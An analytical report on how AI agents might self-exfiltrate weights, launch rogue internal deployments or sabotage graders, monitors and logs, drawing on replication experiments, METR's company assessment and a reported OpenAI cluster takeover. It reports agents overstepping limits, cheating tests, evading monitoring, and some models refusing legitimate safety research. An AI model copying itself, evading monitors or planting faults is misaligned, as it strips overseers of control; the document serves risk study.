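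Limits like these have the unusual advantage of slowing down even more capable models. Such a model might reach the weights in an hour instead of a week, but it would still have to wait for the transfer unless it could change the limit itself. The file may also be smaller than the developer expects, since research from January 2026 found that stolen weights can be heavily compressed.

In 2025 Anthropic announced what it called preliminary controls on the bandwidth leaving the secure environments that hold its models' weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights. Anthropic expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It didn't publish a rate, so outsiders can't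 tell which row of the table applies.

The size of the weights also makes a transfer easy to notice. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who thinks that sending 100 GB through a company's network after each break-in would generate so much suspicious traffic that defenders would almost certainly catch the model. Hintze also expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, but says better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues are less confident, because large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Their objection seems fair for traffic between machines inside an AI company, but it is weaker for traffic leaving the secure environment, where a developer can prohibit any transfer as large as its weights.

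### Security levels for weights

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, based on the attacker that each should withstand. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND had human thieves in mind, and of these an agent working inside a developer's systems most resembles an insider, because it starts with legitimate access and some knowledge of those systems.

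Anthropic's 2025 protections aim to keep weights safe from sophisticated non-state attackers, a goal closest to RAND's third security level. But Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. A misbehaving agent would be that kind of attacker, so the protections may be weakest against it.

Developers' safety policies now give replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that could replicate autonomously. A 2024 revision made this ability a checkpoint that didn't require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved the ability from its tracked categories to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. These changes don't mean that the companies guard their weights less closely. Anthropic, for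 instance, introduced its 2025 protections because of concerns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But a model could now become much better at replicating without this alone triggering stricter safeguards at either company.

### Hardware to run it on

To run, a copy of a large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold its weights. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB, so a 1 TB model needs at least 13 of them for the weights alone. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting two at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, 13 would cost roughly $800 to $1,250 a day.

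An agent would have to pay for those machines or take them over. Paying requires money and an account. In RepliBench, models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple version of the identity check that financial companies use, which would keep them out of much of the ordinary financial system unless a person helped. The Institute expected models with better image generation to do better on this check.

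To take over machines, an agent would need to find servers that it can break into and that have GPUs with enough memory. Only a small fraction of servers on the open internet have such GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this because they gave their agents the address of a target.

A frontier model would be harder to run outside the developer's systems. The open models in Air and colleagues' experiment run on one or two GPUs with freely available software, while the most capable models may need far more hardware and specialised infrastructure. This gives an agent a reason to stay on the developer's systems, where suitable machines are already running.

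### Starting the copy and keeping it running

Starting a copy seems to be easier than maintaining it. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at setting copies up on new machines and maintaining access to those machines.

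All of this took place in controlled settings, with simplified versions of the real tasks. The Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Needing every step to succeed lowers the odds, so a model with an independent 60% chance at each of the four stages would get through all of them only about 13% of the time.

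The earlier RepliBench results need a similar adjustment. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but it had ten attempts at each task. If attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. The success rate per attempt is the relevant figure for an agent that gets only one try.

### Complete replications in 2026

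In newer tests that combined the steps, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a prepared machine, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 over a similar period.

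These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate drops to 15% and Opus 4.6's to about 73%. The higher rates are better for judging capability, because a refusal is weak evidence of what a model can do. The lower rates are closer to what happened when the researchers simply asked.

More important for self-exfiltration, the Anthropic and OpenAI models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen3.5-122B instead, whose weights were already on the machine where the agents worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence about setting up a copy on another machine, but it provides none about getting a frontier model's weights out of its developer's secure storage.

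The open models did copy themselves. In the first set of tests, Qwen3.5-122B made 47 attempts without refusing. It gained full control of the target in 30, found its own files in 12 and transferred them in nine, all of which ended with a working copy. After the break-in, attempts usually failed because the context window filled up or the transfer timed out. Better harnesses could probably prevent some of these failures, so the 19% success rate is a poor guide to what the same model could do with more preparation.

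The smaller Qwen3.6-27B also produced a chain of copies. From a single prompt on a machine in Canada, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each time launching the new copy to attack the next target. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, far shorter than the summer's detection lags of a week or more. Across the experiments, a single copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

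The targets were easy, however, each with one deliberately simple weakness and none of the defensive layers a real company would use. The speed of the chain therefore shows how quickly a model can copy itself when break-ins are easy, and a real attack could take much longer or fail. O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He still thought this was probably the first time a model had shown it could exploit weaknesses to copy itself to a new server.

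Models small enough to run on cheap hardware might be able to spread across poorly secured consumer devices, such as television boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach the same level by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate.

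Replication of this kind would be slow. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study, getting the smaller model running takes 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one takes 71 to 150 hours. The larger model had to be spread over 15 devices because they had so little memory. GLM-5.2 completed its replication on simulated devices that required no authentication, and Anthropic has not publicly shown a model spreading by itself between real consumer devices.

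Cheap devices remove much of the hardware barrier, but only for small models. Anthropic estimated that a network as large as Kimwolf, an existing botnet of similar devices, could hold about 133,000 copies with the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100s, according to Centrum.cz. An escaped frontier model would have far less capacity on such a network than it had at its developer. The network would still be hard to shut down because it has no central machine to switch off.

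### When a copy does harm

Copied weights cause no harm until someone runs them. Leike's argument gives a good reason to prevent self-exfiltration, since the developer might never be able to withdraw the file, but an irreversible act isn't necessarily harmful. If the run ends when the file reaches an outside server, any harm is dependent on someone finding the file, putting it on suitable machines and using it.

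Dependence on other people is less reassuring here than it is for most dependent harms. The overcharging fix needs the approval of a particular colleague, who can refuse, but a leaked model needs only one group to find and use it. As an invented example, if 100 groups each had an independent 3% chance of doing so, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would. A harm can therefore depend on other people and still be likely. In Redwood Research's version of this threat, whoever runs the stolen model also retrains it to remove its safety training. The model wouldn't need to share their aims or have an aim that outlasted the original run.

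If the run also secures hardware and starts the copy, the harm can continue without anyone else's involvement. But the copy is a new run with an empty context window. Unlike the overcharging fix, which repeats the same mistake every night, the copy's behaviour depends on what it is told and on the character it acts from. An escaped copy without instructions might do nothing harmful, or might not act at all. Prompts and notes can provide a simple form of cross-run continuity. In Palisade's chain, each agent passed the original prompt to the next copy. In Anthropic's tests on cheap devices, notes passed from one generation to the next raised the smaller model's success at getting set up from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz.

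Leike didn't assume that a successful escape would be a catastrophe. He thought an escaped model would probably fail to keep up with the leading developers, because it would need a large number of GPUs and world-class skill in machine learning to improve itself. It might instead find a way to pay its own computing bills, possibly through crime. Other people could steal or misuse it. He also observed that with better security, the models that still escaped would be more capable and could do more harm. His argument supports treating self-exfiltration as a serious loss of control over one model, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such a loss would become a catastrophe.

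### Whether it has happened

As of 9 October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a real case of a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems, and Sourbut still listed full escape as hypothetical.

Some models have tried to copy their own weights in tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's results for the 2024 model o1, which tried to copy what it took to be its weights in 2% of cases where it found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. Air and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. The researchers designed these situations to prompt such attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate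 by the end of 2025.

The lack of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence because developers don't always notice escapes quickly. After the July attack, some critics demanded that OpenAI prove no copy of its model was running elsewhere, since the company had taken days to notice the original escape. Others replied that the weights are on separate, better-guarded machines, and that reaching them and sending them out would leave many more traces than escaping from a sandbox. This makes an undetected theft unlikely, but it isn't the proof the critics demanded, because outsiders still have to rely on the developer to have looked for those traces.

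### Time, access and what must follow

The calculated time to transfer a 1 TB model ranges from about two hours to three months at the rates considered here. In Palisade's experiments, placing and starting a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, but the experiments used smaller models and easy targets. Nobody has published a measurement of how long an agent would need to reach a frontier developer's stored weights, so any figure for the whole run is partly a judgement.

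Judging by what developers have published about their security, an agent would need permission to read the weights, or a way to get it, and a route out of the secure environment that lets enough data through. Administrator rights on the machine that runs its commands wouldn't be enough, but the agent wouldn't need most of the other access an employee has.

After the run, someone has to load the copied weights onto suitable hardware and use them, unless the agent has already arranged this. The minimum of 13 H100s for a 1 TB model is calculated, but whether someone would run the weights, and whether a copy the agent started itself would go on to do serious harm, are matters of judgement.

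## Starting an unmonitored deployment inside the developer

An agent can also escape supervision without leaving its developer, by starting more agents on the developer's own machines, which already store the weights and have the processors to run them. It doesn't have to send the weights out, so limits on outgoing data don't stop it, and it doesn't have to rent hardware or pass an identity check. If the new agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, they are a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

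The developer can still switch off unmonitored copies running inside the company, because it controls the machines and accounts and can withdraw the weights. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations, which it could not have done with a copy on someone else's server.

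But a developer can't switch off a system it hasn't found. OpenAI took nine days to find the last version of those models, which got little use. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone had hidden it. Unauthorised agents could take longer to find, especially if they used little computing power.

### What the launching run has to arrange

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to make a training program faster. The agent uses up its allowance of computing power without much success. It then starts a job on idle machines, under the engineer's name, in which six more agents each try a different idea. One of them finds a small improvement. The first agent reports it and stops without mentioning the job, which has no end date, so the six agents keep running through the weekend. The company now has a rogue deployment, even though the first agent may only have been trying to speed up the program.

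The job takes a lot of computing power, mostly to run a frontier model rather than the six harnesses. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that agents could take roughly the computing power available to the employee they worked for. At Anthropic, an agent might have obtained enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. One copy can usually serve several agents at once, so the six could share it.

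The agents also need a model to call. OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires two people to approve access to the weights. In May 2026 Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. But an agent can use the model without reading the weights. If its work already involves sending requests to a model the company is running, new agents may be able to use the same service.

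The six agents might be outside normal monitoring simply because nobody connected their job to it. Staying unnoticed is harder, because the job appears in cloud logs and billing records, and its network traffic may attract attention. If someone investigates, the logs, bills and traffic all have to fit the same innocent explanation.

The job also has to outlast the run that started it, so it has to execute outside the first agent's sandbox. It still ends if its credentials expire, another team needs the machines, or someone questions its cost.

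A deployment can last longer if it replaces the parts it loses. Call each job on its own set of machines an installation. If people remove each installation at an average rate r, and each one starts new ones at an average rate s, then the deployment has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if s is greater than r. For a deployment that begins with one installation, that chance is

1 − r/s

For example, suppose an installation lasts a week on average and starts a new one every ten days. Each leaves 0.7 successors on average, so the deployment dies out after an average of about 3.3 installations. If each starts a new one every five days instead, the deployment has a 29% chance of lasting indefinitely. This assumes that there are always more machines available and that people find each installation separately. Anyone who finds one will probably look for others, so the true chance is lower.

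The launching run can end long before the deployment has any important effect. The agents that continue are new runs, as an escaped copy would be, and what they do depends on the instructions they start with. In the example, their instructions are to speed up a program, so they might do nothing worse than waste computing power, which is a self-continuing harm. Any more serious harm depends on what the new agents do, so for the launching run it is a dependent harm, even though no person has to cooperate.

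### Why internal agents may have unusual access

Few customers would let an agent start jobs across a data centre, but an AI company has reasons to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, points out that an agent helping to train the next model would need a great deal of computing power. An agent that reviews the company's code might be able to read the company's security and oversight code.

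The primer separates permission to read information, to write new code or tools, and to put changes into effect, for example by merging code without human review. An agent with all three could change the systems it works on. Stix and colleagues argue that, without deliberate limits, this access could extend to the agent's own weights, training and oversight, or to those of its successors. An agent with more access can also do more difficult work, so a company competing with others has a reason to keep the limits loose.

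Safeguards may be weaker inside a company too. The company can use a model before adding the safeguards it would use for customers, and some research uses "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. A company also has less incentive to make a model safe for its own staff than for the public, because a public release puts its reputation at stake. Internal use can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

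Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this was speculation in 2025, because there was no public evidence of what internal models could access. OpenAI's later figures on agents that launch and monitor training runs suggest that Stix and colleagues were right about at least some of the access. The July attack also supports their concern about safeguards. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than on research workloads, such as the test in which the attack began.

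### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives the best evidence on whether agents could start a rogue deployment at a real company. It covers agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR assessed whole companies rather than particular models because the risk also depends on how a company uses and monitors its agents. It wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that disclosed only the confidential information the companies had approved. METR examined whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed.

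To judge the agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take a person weeks.

They did much worse at avoiding detection. 80,000 Hours reports that METR tested Anthropic's best internal models on 32 strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, half of which worked, and the models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. They also made obvious mistakes that drew the monitors' attention. In a test of broader judgement, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of its four runs. An agent with this mix of abilities could probably start a job but would struggle to keep it running through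 an investigation.

For evidence on motive, METR relied mostly on how agents had behaved in incidents gathered from the companies, published documents and its own evaluations. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. On one programming task, according to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use a particular older model through an account that had no credit left. Opus 4.6 searched online for a free model and used that instead.

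80,000 Hours argues that the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment is to get extra computing power, which could help it finish its task. This motive only has to last as long as the run, so it gives the agent little reason to keep the deployment going afterwards or to make it hard to shut down. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The evidence for a motive to start a small deployment is therefore much better than for a motive to defend one.

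The companies' uneven monitoring left agents some opportunity to start an unmonitored deployment. The METR researcher who played a hostile model at Anthropic expected the company to catch such a model within days, or weeks at most, and to undo most of its work. But even in a week, an agent working day and night at four times an expert's speed could do work that would take the expert about 670 hours, or 17 ordinary working weeks. Most of that work would have to consist of fairly short tasks.

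METR's verdict depends on what the deployment would have to withstand:

| Kind of deployment | What it would have to withstand | METR's verdict for early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Casual oversight | Plausible |
| Hidden, at significant scale | An active investigation by the company | Beyond the agents' ability |
| Robust against shutdown | A high-priority effort by the company to shut it down | Beyond the agents' ability |

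METR qualified the first of these verdicts with "plausibly", but 80,000 Hours presents it as settled. The verdict is about what agents could have done, based on evidence about their abilities and the companies' security. It doesn't mean that anyone found a rogue deployment at one of the four companies.

The companies had no right to approve the final text, but any that expected an embarrassing result could withdraw silently, so the four that stayed may be better protected than the rest of the industry. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell where a rogue deployment would have been easiest to start.

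The verdict applies to four weeks in early 2026. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

### The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster

Four months after METR's assessment period ended, agents at OpenAI gained much of the control that a rogue deployment would need. On 19 July 2026, agents in a test of hacking ability found keys that earlier runs had left in a shared software store. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, these agents had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face and ran on a different model from the one that had led it. The keys gave them administrator access to the store. Agents also used a publicly known flaw to break out of their restrictions, and from there gained administrator control of a cluster of connected machines that OpenAI used for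 research.

OpenAI's security software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the security software. By about 16:35 they had started their own software on the cluster with elevated permissions. At 17:34 an agent solved the hacking challenge that OpenAI had set it. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

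Stopping the runs didn't remove everything. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of processes that models had created. OpenAI also had to rebuild the cluster.

This was probably not a rogue deployment by METR's definition, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew the test was running, although it had not permitted what they did. It fits Shlegeris's broader definition, a deployment without the developer's safety measures, a little better because the test ran with some safeguards off, but OpenAI had turned them off deliberately.

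The agents also lacked some of what a hidden deployment needs. They had plenty of computing power, and some of their processes remained after responders began stopping the runs. But the security software had noticed unusual activity hours before the agents controlled the cluster, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent using that control to start more copies of a model. The incident shows that agents could take over machines suitable for a rogue deployment, but it is much weaker evidence that they would start one.

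It also shows how one run can help another without sharing its aim. Earlier agents left behind keys that still worked six days later, and different agents found them. The earlier agents didn't have to plan for this. The takeover is a poor test of what a single run could do from scratch, because the agents that day began with the results of other runs.

Outsiders can check little of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but their investigation did not cover the takeover of the cluster. 80,000 Hours notes that there is still no independent account of the takeover.

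OpenAI has since set itself tighter deadlines. When a monitor finds concerning activity, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff on call can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. On 19 July, a pause an hour after the alert would have come at 13:03, before the agents read the stored passwords and long before they controlled the cluster. But the company can only meet these targets for agents that its monitors cover. OpenAI wants to cover every workload in which a model has tools, but its monitors may not cover a hidden deployment. The best chance to catch one may be during the run that launches it, while the company is still watching the agent that starts it.

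### How soon a robust deployment might be possible

At the end of August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a personal forecast that frontier agents would likely be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Her forecast is consistent with METR's spring verdict, which covered older models and came with a warning of rapid change. Cotra was one of the two researchers who led the spring assessment, so her forecast is not an independent second opinion.

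Cotra's argument rests largely on how much agents' behaviour had changed. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs, and they tried to alter the records of what they had done. She felt that the July attack was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. She thinks another change of that size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running.

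In her scenario, the deployment draws in newer and more capable models and weakens the company's security and monitoring. The company meanwhile hands more of its work to AI, until the deployment controls the development of future models. By then governments and militaries may depend on those models. Cotra's forecast concerns only the ability to take the first step, though some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months and objected that most ways for an AI to seize power would not be available by then. The later steps would take much longer than a single run and would need either a lasting aim or some way to pass one on.

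Another sceptical reply was that OpenAI could have prevented the July escape by testing its agents on machines with no outside connections. That might work for a hacking test, but not for an agent whose job is to write code and launch experiments on the company's systems. Such an agent would also be better placed to start a rogue deployment.

The forecast is weakest on motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer to pass tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. It found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers. If that is right, agents with ordinary, solvable tasks have much less reason to set up a lasting unmonitored deployment. Cotra answers that the agents weren't trying very hard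 to be stealthy, and could easily have tried harder if human investigators had been the obstacle. People might also read the records that the agents tried to alter.

Cotra may be right that they would have tried, but the evidence doesn't support "easily." In METR's spring tests, agents were weak at this kind of work, and the lack of quick feedback may make it hard to train. 80,000 Hours points out that companies badly want models that plan better, but that nobody knows whether scaling up current methods will be enough. A model could improve a great deal by February and still fail to survive a determined investigation. Her forecast is a reasonable warning from someone who saw the July records, but its date is not well established.

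### Time, access and what must follow

Nobody has published a measurement of how long an agent would need to start a rogue deployment. Launching a job that the agent already has permission to launch might take minutes, but that is a judgement. The nearest measurement comes from 19 July, when about four and a half hours passed between the first alert and the agents running their own software on the cluster. Several agents contributed, and they had keys from earlier runs. One METR researcher judged that a small deployment at one company would then last days or at most weeks.

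To start a minimal deployment, an agent would need permission to start jobs and a way to call a model, and an ordinary employee's access may include both. A deployment that could withstand an investigation would probably also need administrator rights, so that it could move between machines and replace lost credentials. Both claims are judgements, although METR based its view of minimal deployments on how four real companies worked.

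After the launching run ends, the new agents have to do something harmful before the company finds them and switches them off. Whether they would do so is also a matter of judgement, and it depends heavily on the instructions the launching run left them.

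## Sabotaging safety-relevant code

Unlike copied weights and hidden agents, a change to a program can do harm without somebody, or some later run, exploiting it. Once a developer merges the change, the software does the wrong thing every time it runs, and staff keep running it because they think it works. The edit may take only minutes, but it is harder for the change to go unnoticed after the run for long enough to matter.

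### Which code, and what a fault would do

Safety-relevant code includes several kinds of software, and a fault in each would have a different effect.

| Software | What it does | What a fault could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training graders | Score a model's attempts during training, which reinforces whatever scores well | The model learns behaviour that nobody wanted |
| Test suites | Check a model for dangerous abilities and habits | The developer trusts a model it should have held back |
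| Monitors | Scan agents' actions and reasoning | Nobody gets an alert when an agent misbehaves |
| Logs | Record what agents did | Investigators can't work out what happened |
| Access rules | Decide which systems an agent can reach | An agent reaches accounts, machines or weights it shouldn't |

Grader faults are unusual because fixing the code doesn't fix a model already trained with it. Training has built the bad behaviour into the weights, so the developer has to go back to an earlier version or train the behaviour out. A broken monitor, by contrast, works again as soon as someone repairs it. Faults in monitors, logs and access rules also do little damage by themselves. They make other harms easier, such as a rogue deployment, but an agent still has to exploit the gap.

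Developers also introduce faults like these by accident. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and fixed many. But in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it missed some and trained the model on faulty tasks. It also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed a significant safety risk with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. If accidental faults can get past people who are looking for them, deliberate ones probably can too.

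### From edit to discovery

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to speed up the program that grades a model's answers to programming problems. The agent does so, but in the same change it makes the grader accept some answers that don't work. This takes a few minutes and requires only permission to edit the grader, which the agent already needs for the task.

The run ends with the change waiting for review. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, says that before code enters a shared codebase, a person has to review it, and a Claude model reviews it automatically but can't block it. Until the human reviewer approves the change, the harm is dependent, as with the overcharging fix.

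After someone merges the change, it has no effect until a training run uses the grader. From then on, training rewards answers that don't work, and the damage grows until someone fixes the fault. An engineer might find it while editing the same file, or a researcher might read a sample of high-scoring answers and notice that some are wrong. The fault might also come to light if the finished model does unexpectedly badly on a different test.

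The agent can't intervene to protect its sabotage after its run ends. A human saboteur could answer a reviewer's questions, explain away a strange result or remove the fault when someone starts looking. The agent can leave a misleading explanation with its change, but it can't respond to a question it didn't expect. A later run of the same model could respond, but it wouldn't know the fault was deliberate unless it was told.

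### How long a change survives

Suppose that k checks take place after the edit, and each has an independent probability q of finding the fault. The chance that the change survives them all is

(1 − q)^k

If q is 0.2, the change survives ten checks with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Other values give very different results:

| Chance that one check finds the fault | Survives 5 checks | Survives 10 checks | Survives 20 checks |
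|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | About one in a million |

These probabilities are illustrative, but q may be low, since auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) had trouble finding sabotage that researchers had planted.

The timing of the checks also matters. If the company checks the grader once a week and q is 0.2, it will take five weeks on average to find the fault, which has only a 5.5% chance of surviving a 13-week training run. The company would usually lose several weeks of training but find the fault before it had a finished model. In a two-week run, the fault would survive 64% of the time, and the company would have to rely on tests of the finished model.

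The formula's weakest assumption is that the checks are independent. Suppose that half of all faults are obvious enough for each check to have a 40% chance of finding them, while the other half are invisible to every check. The first check still finds 20% of faults on average, but a fault now has about a 50% chance of surviving ten checks, because repeating a check doesn't help with the invisible ones. Ten reviewers who read the same lines with the same assumptions may catch little more than one reviewer would. A Claude model that reviews code written by another Claude model may miss some of the same faults.

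An agent could improve its odds by planting several faults, but this would also make it easier to catch. With five separate faults that each have an 11% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 43%. However, someone will almost certainly find at least one of the five. Anthropic expects that catching even a small percentage of attempts would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because staff would then search for the rest.

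### One large fault or many small ones

A saboteur might make one well-chosen change or make safety research slightly worse thousands of times. Anthropic distinguishes these strategies by how often the model must misbehave and how difficult the hardest action is. Targeted sabotage requires few actions, but the agent has to find a high-impact opportunity that nobody is likely to notice it taking. Diffuse sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poor work across many tasks, requires only easy actions, such as writing slow code or pursuing an unpromising idea, but the model has to do this very often to have much effect.

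Only targeted sabotage fits in one run. An agent that wastes a day on one experiment delays only that experiment. To hold back a whole research programme, many runs would have to do poor work. They could coordinate, which requires cross-run continuity, or they could share the same disposition. If training has given a model a dislike of research that would restrict it, every run that gets such a task might do it a little worse, without any memory or messages passing between runs.

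A shared disposition like that doesn't need a lasting plan, but it has to appear in many contexts, so testers have many chances to see it. Anthropic relies mainly on not having found one. It thinks monitoring is a weak safeguard against diffuse sandbagging, because a model may not need to reason in writing about how to do a bad job. In early 2026 the company thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to make an experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long, since people were still involved in every critical part of the work. It expected this protection to weaken as agents did more research without human involvement.

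*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines Z as the number of bad actions needed for effective research sabotage. One proposed safeguard is to reset the data centre between rounds of work so that agents have fewer ways to coordinate, but a reset wouldn't remove a disposition that is part of the weights. The paper also warns that a system that becomes more capable during use might find actions that do more harm, which would lower Z. Some sabotage that takes many runs today could therefore fit in one run later.

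Anthropic thinks that poisoning a successor's training data would take far more data than a model can produce in a single transcript. One bad run therefore wouldn't be enough unless the agent tampered with something that many other runs use, such as a popular internal tool. Later agents could then produce the bad data without sharing or knowing about the first agent's aim. This is probably the best way for a short run to have a large effect, but it puts the fault in a tool that many people use and might inspect.

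### A model that learned to cheat and began to sabotage

Agents might sabotage safety code even if nobody trained them to do it. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude.

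The model learned to cheat, and its bad behaviour also spread to situations unrelated to getting a better score. It hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* notes that nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this. Evoke Security (2025) reports that 12% of the time, the model sabotaged code in a way that would make reward hacking harder for researchers to detect.

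At that rate, a company that gave the model 20 similar tasks could expect two or three attempts. This is high enough to take seriously, but researchers had deliberately helped the model to cheat, so the rate isn't an estimate for models in ordinary use. It also counts attempts rather than successes, and the weakened code might have failed the first review.

Anthropic later described the model as having a general tendency to misbehave, rather than a coherent goal, because its bad behaviour varied from one setting to another. The company finds this somewhat reassuring, with good reason for plans that need many coordinated steps. It is less reassuring for harm that takes a single change, because one run can weaken a detector even if another run of the same model would have repaired it.

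The study also suggests that if a faulty grader rewards cheating, and cheating leads to sabotage, the next model might damage other safety code without any instruction from the agent that introduced the fault. The Decoder highlighted the finding that strict instructions against cheating made sabotage more likely. Anthropic has since adopted a countermeasure from the same research, called inoculation prompting, in its riskiest training settings. It tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that the model is less likely to connect it with other misbehaviour.

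### Tests of ordinary models

Models without this special training have behaved much better. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published two rounds of tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The first, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Another model played the user and made up the results of every command. The tasks included producing training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors, and in some tasks the research would change the model under test.

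The researchers found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but every case that people reviewed was a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable explanation for doing something suboptimal. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text for the study itself. Refusals can also slow safety research, but the researcher knows about them and can do the work another way.

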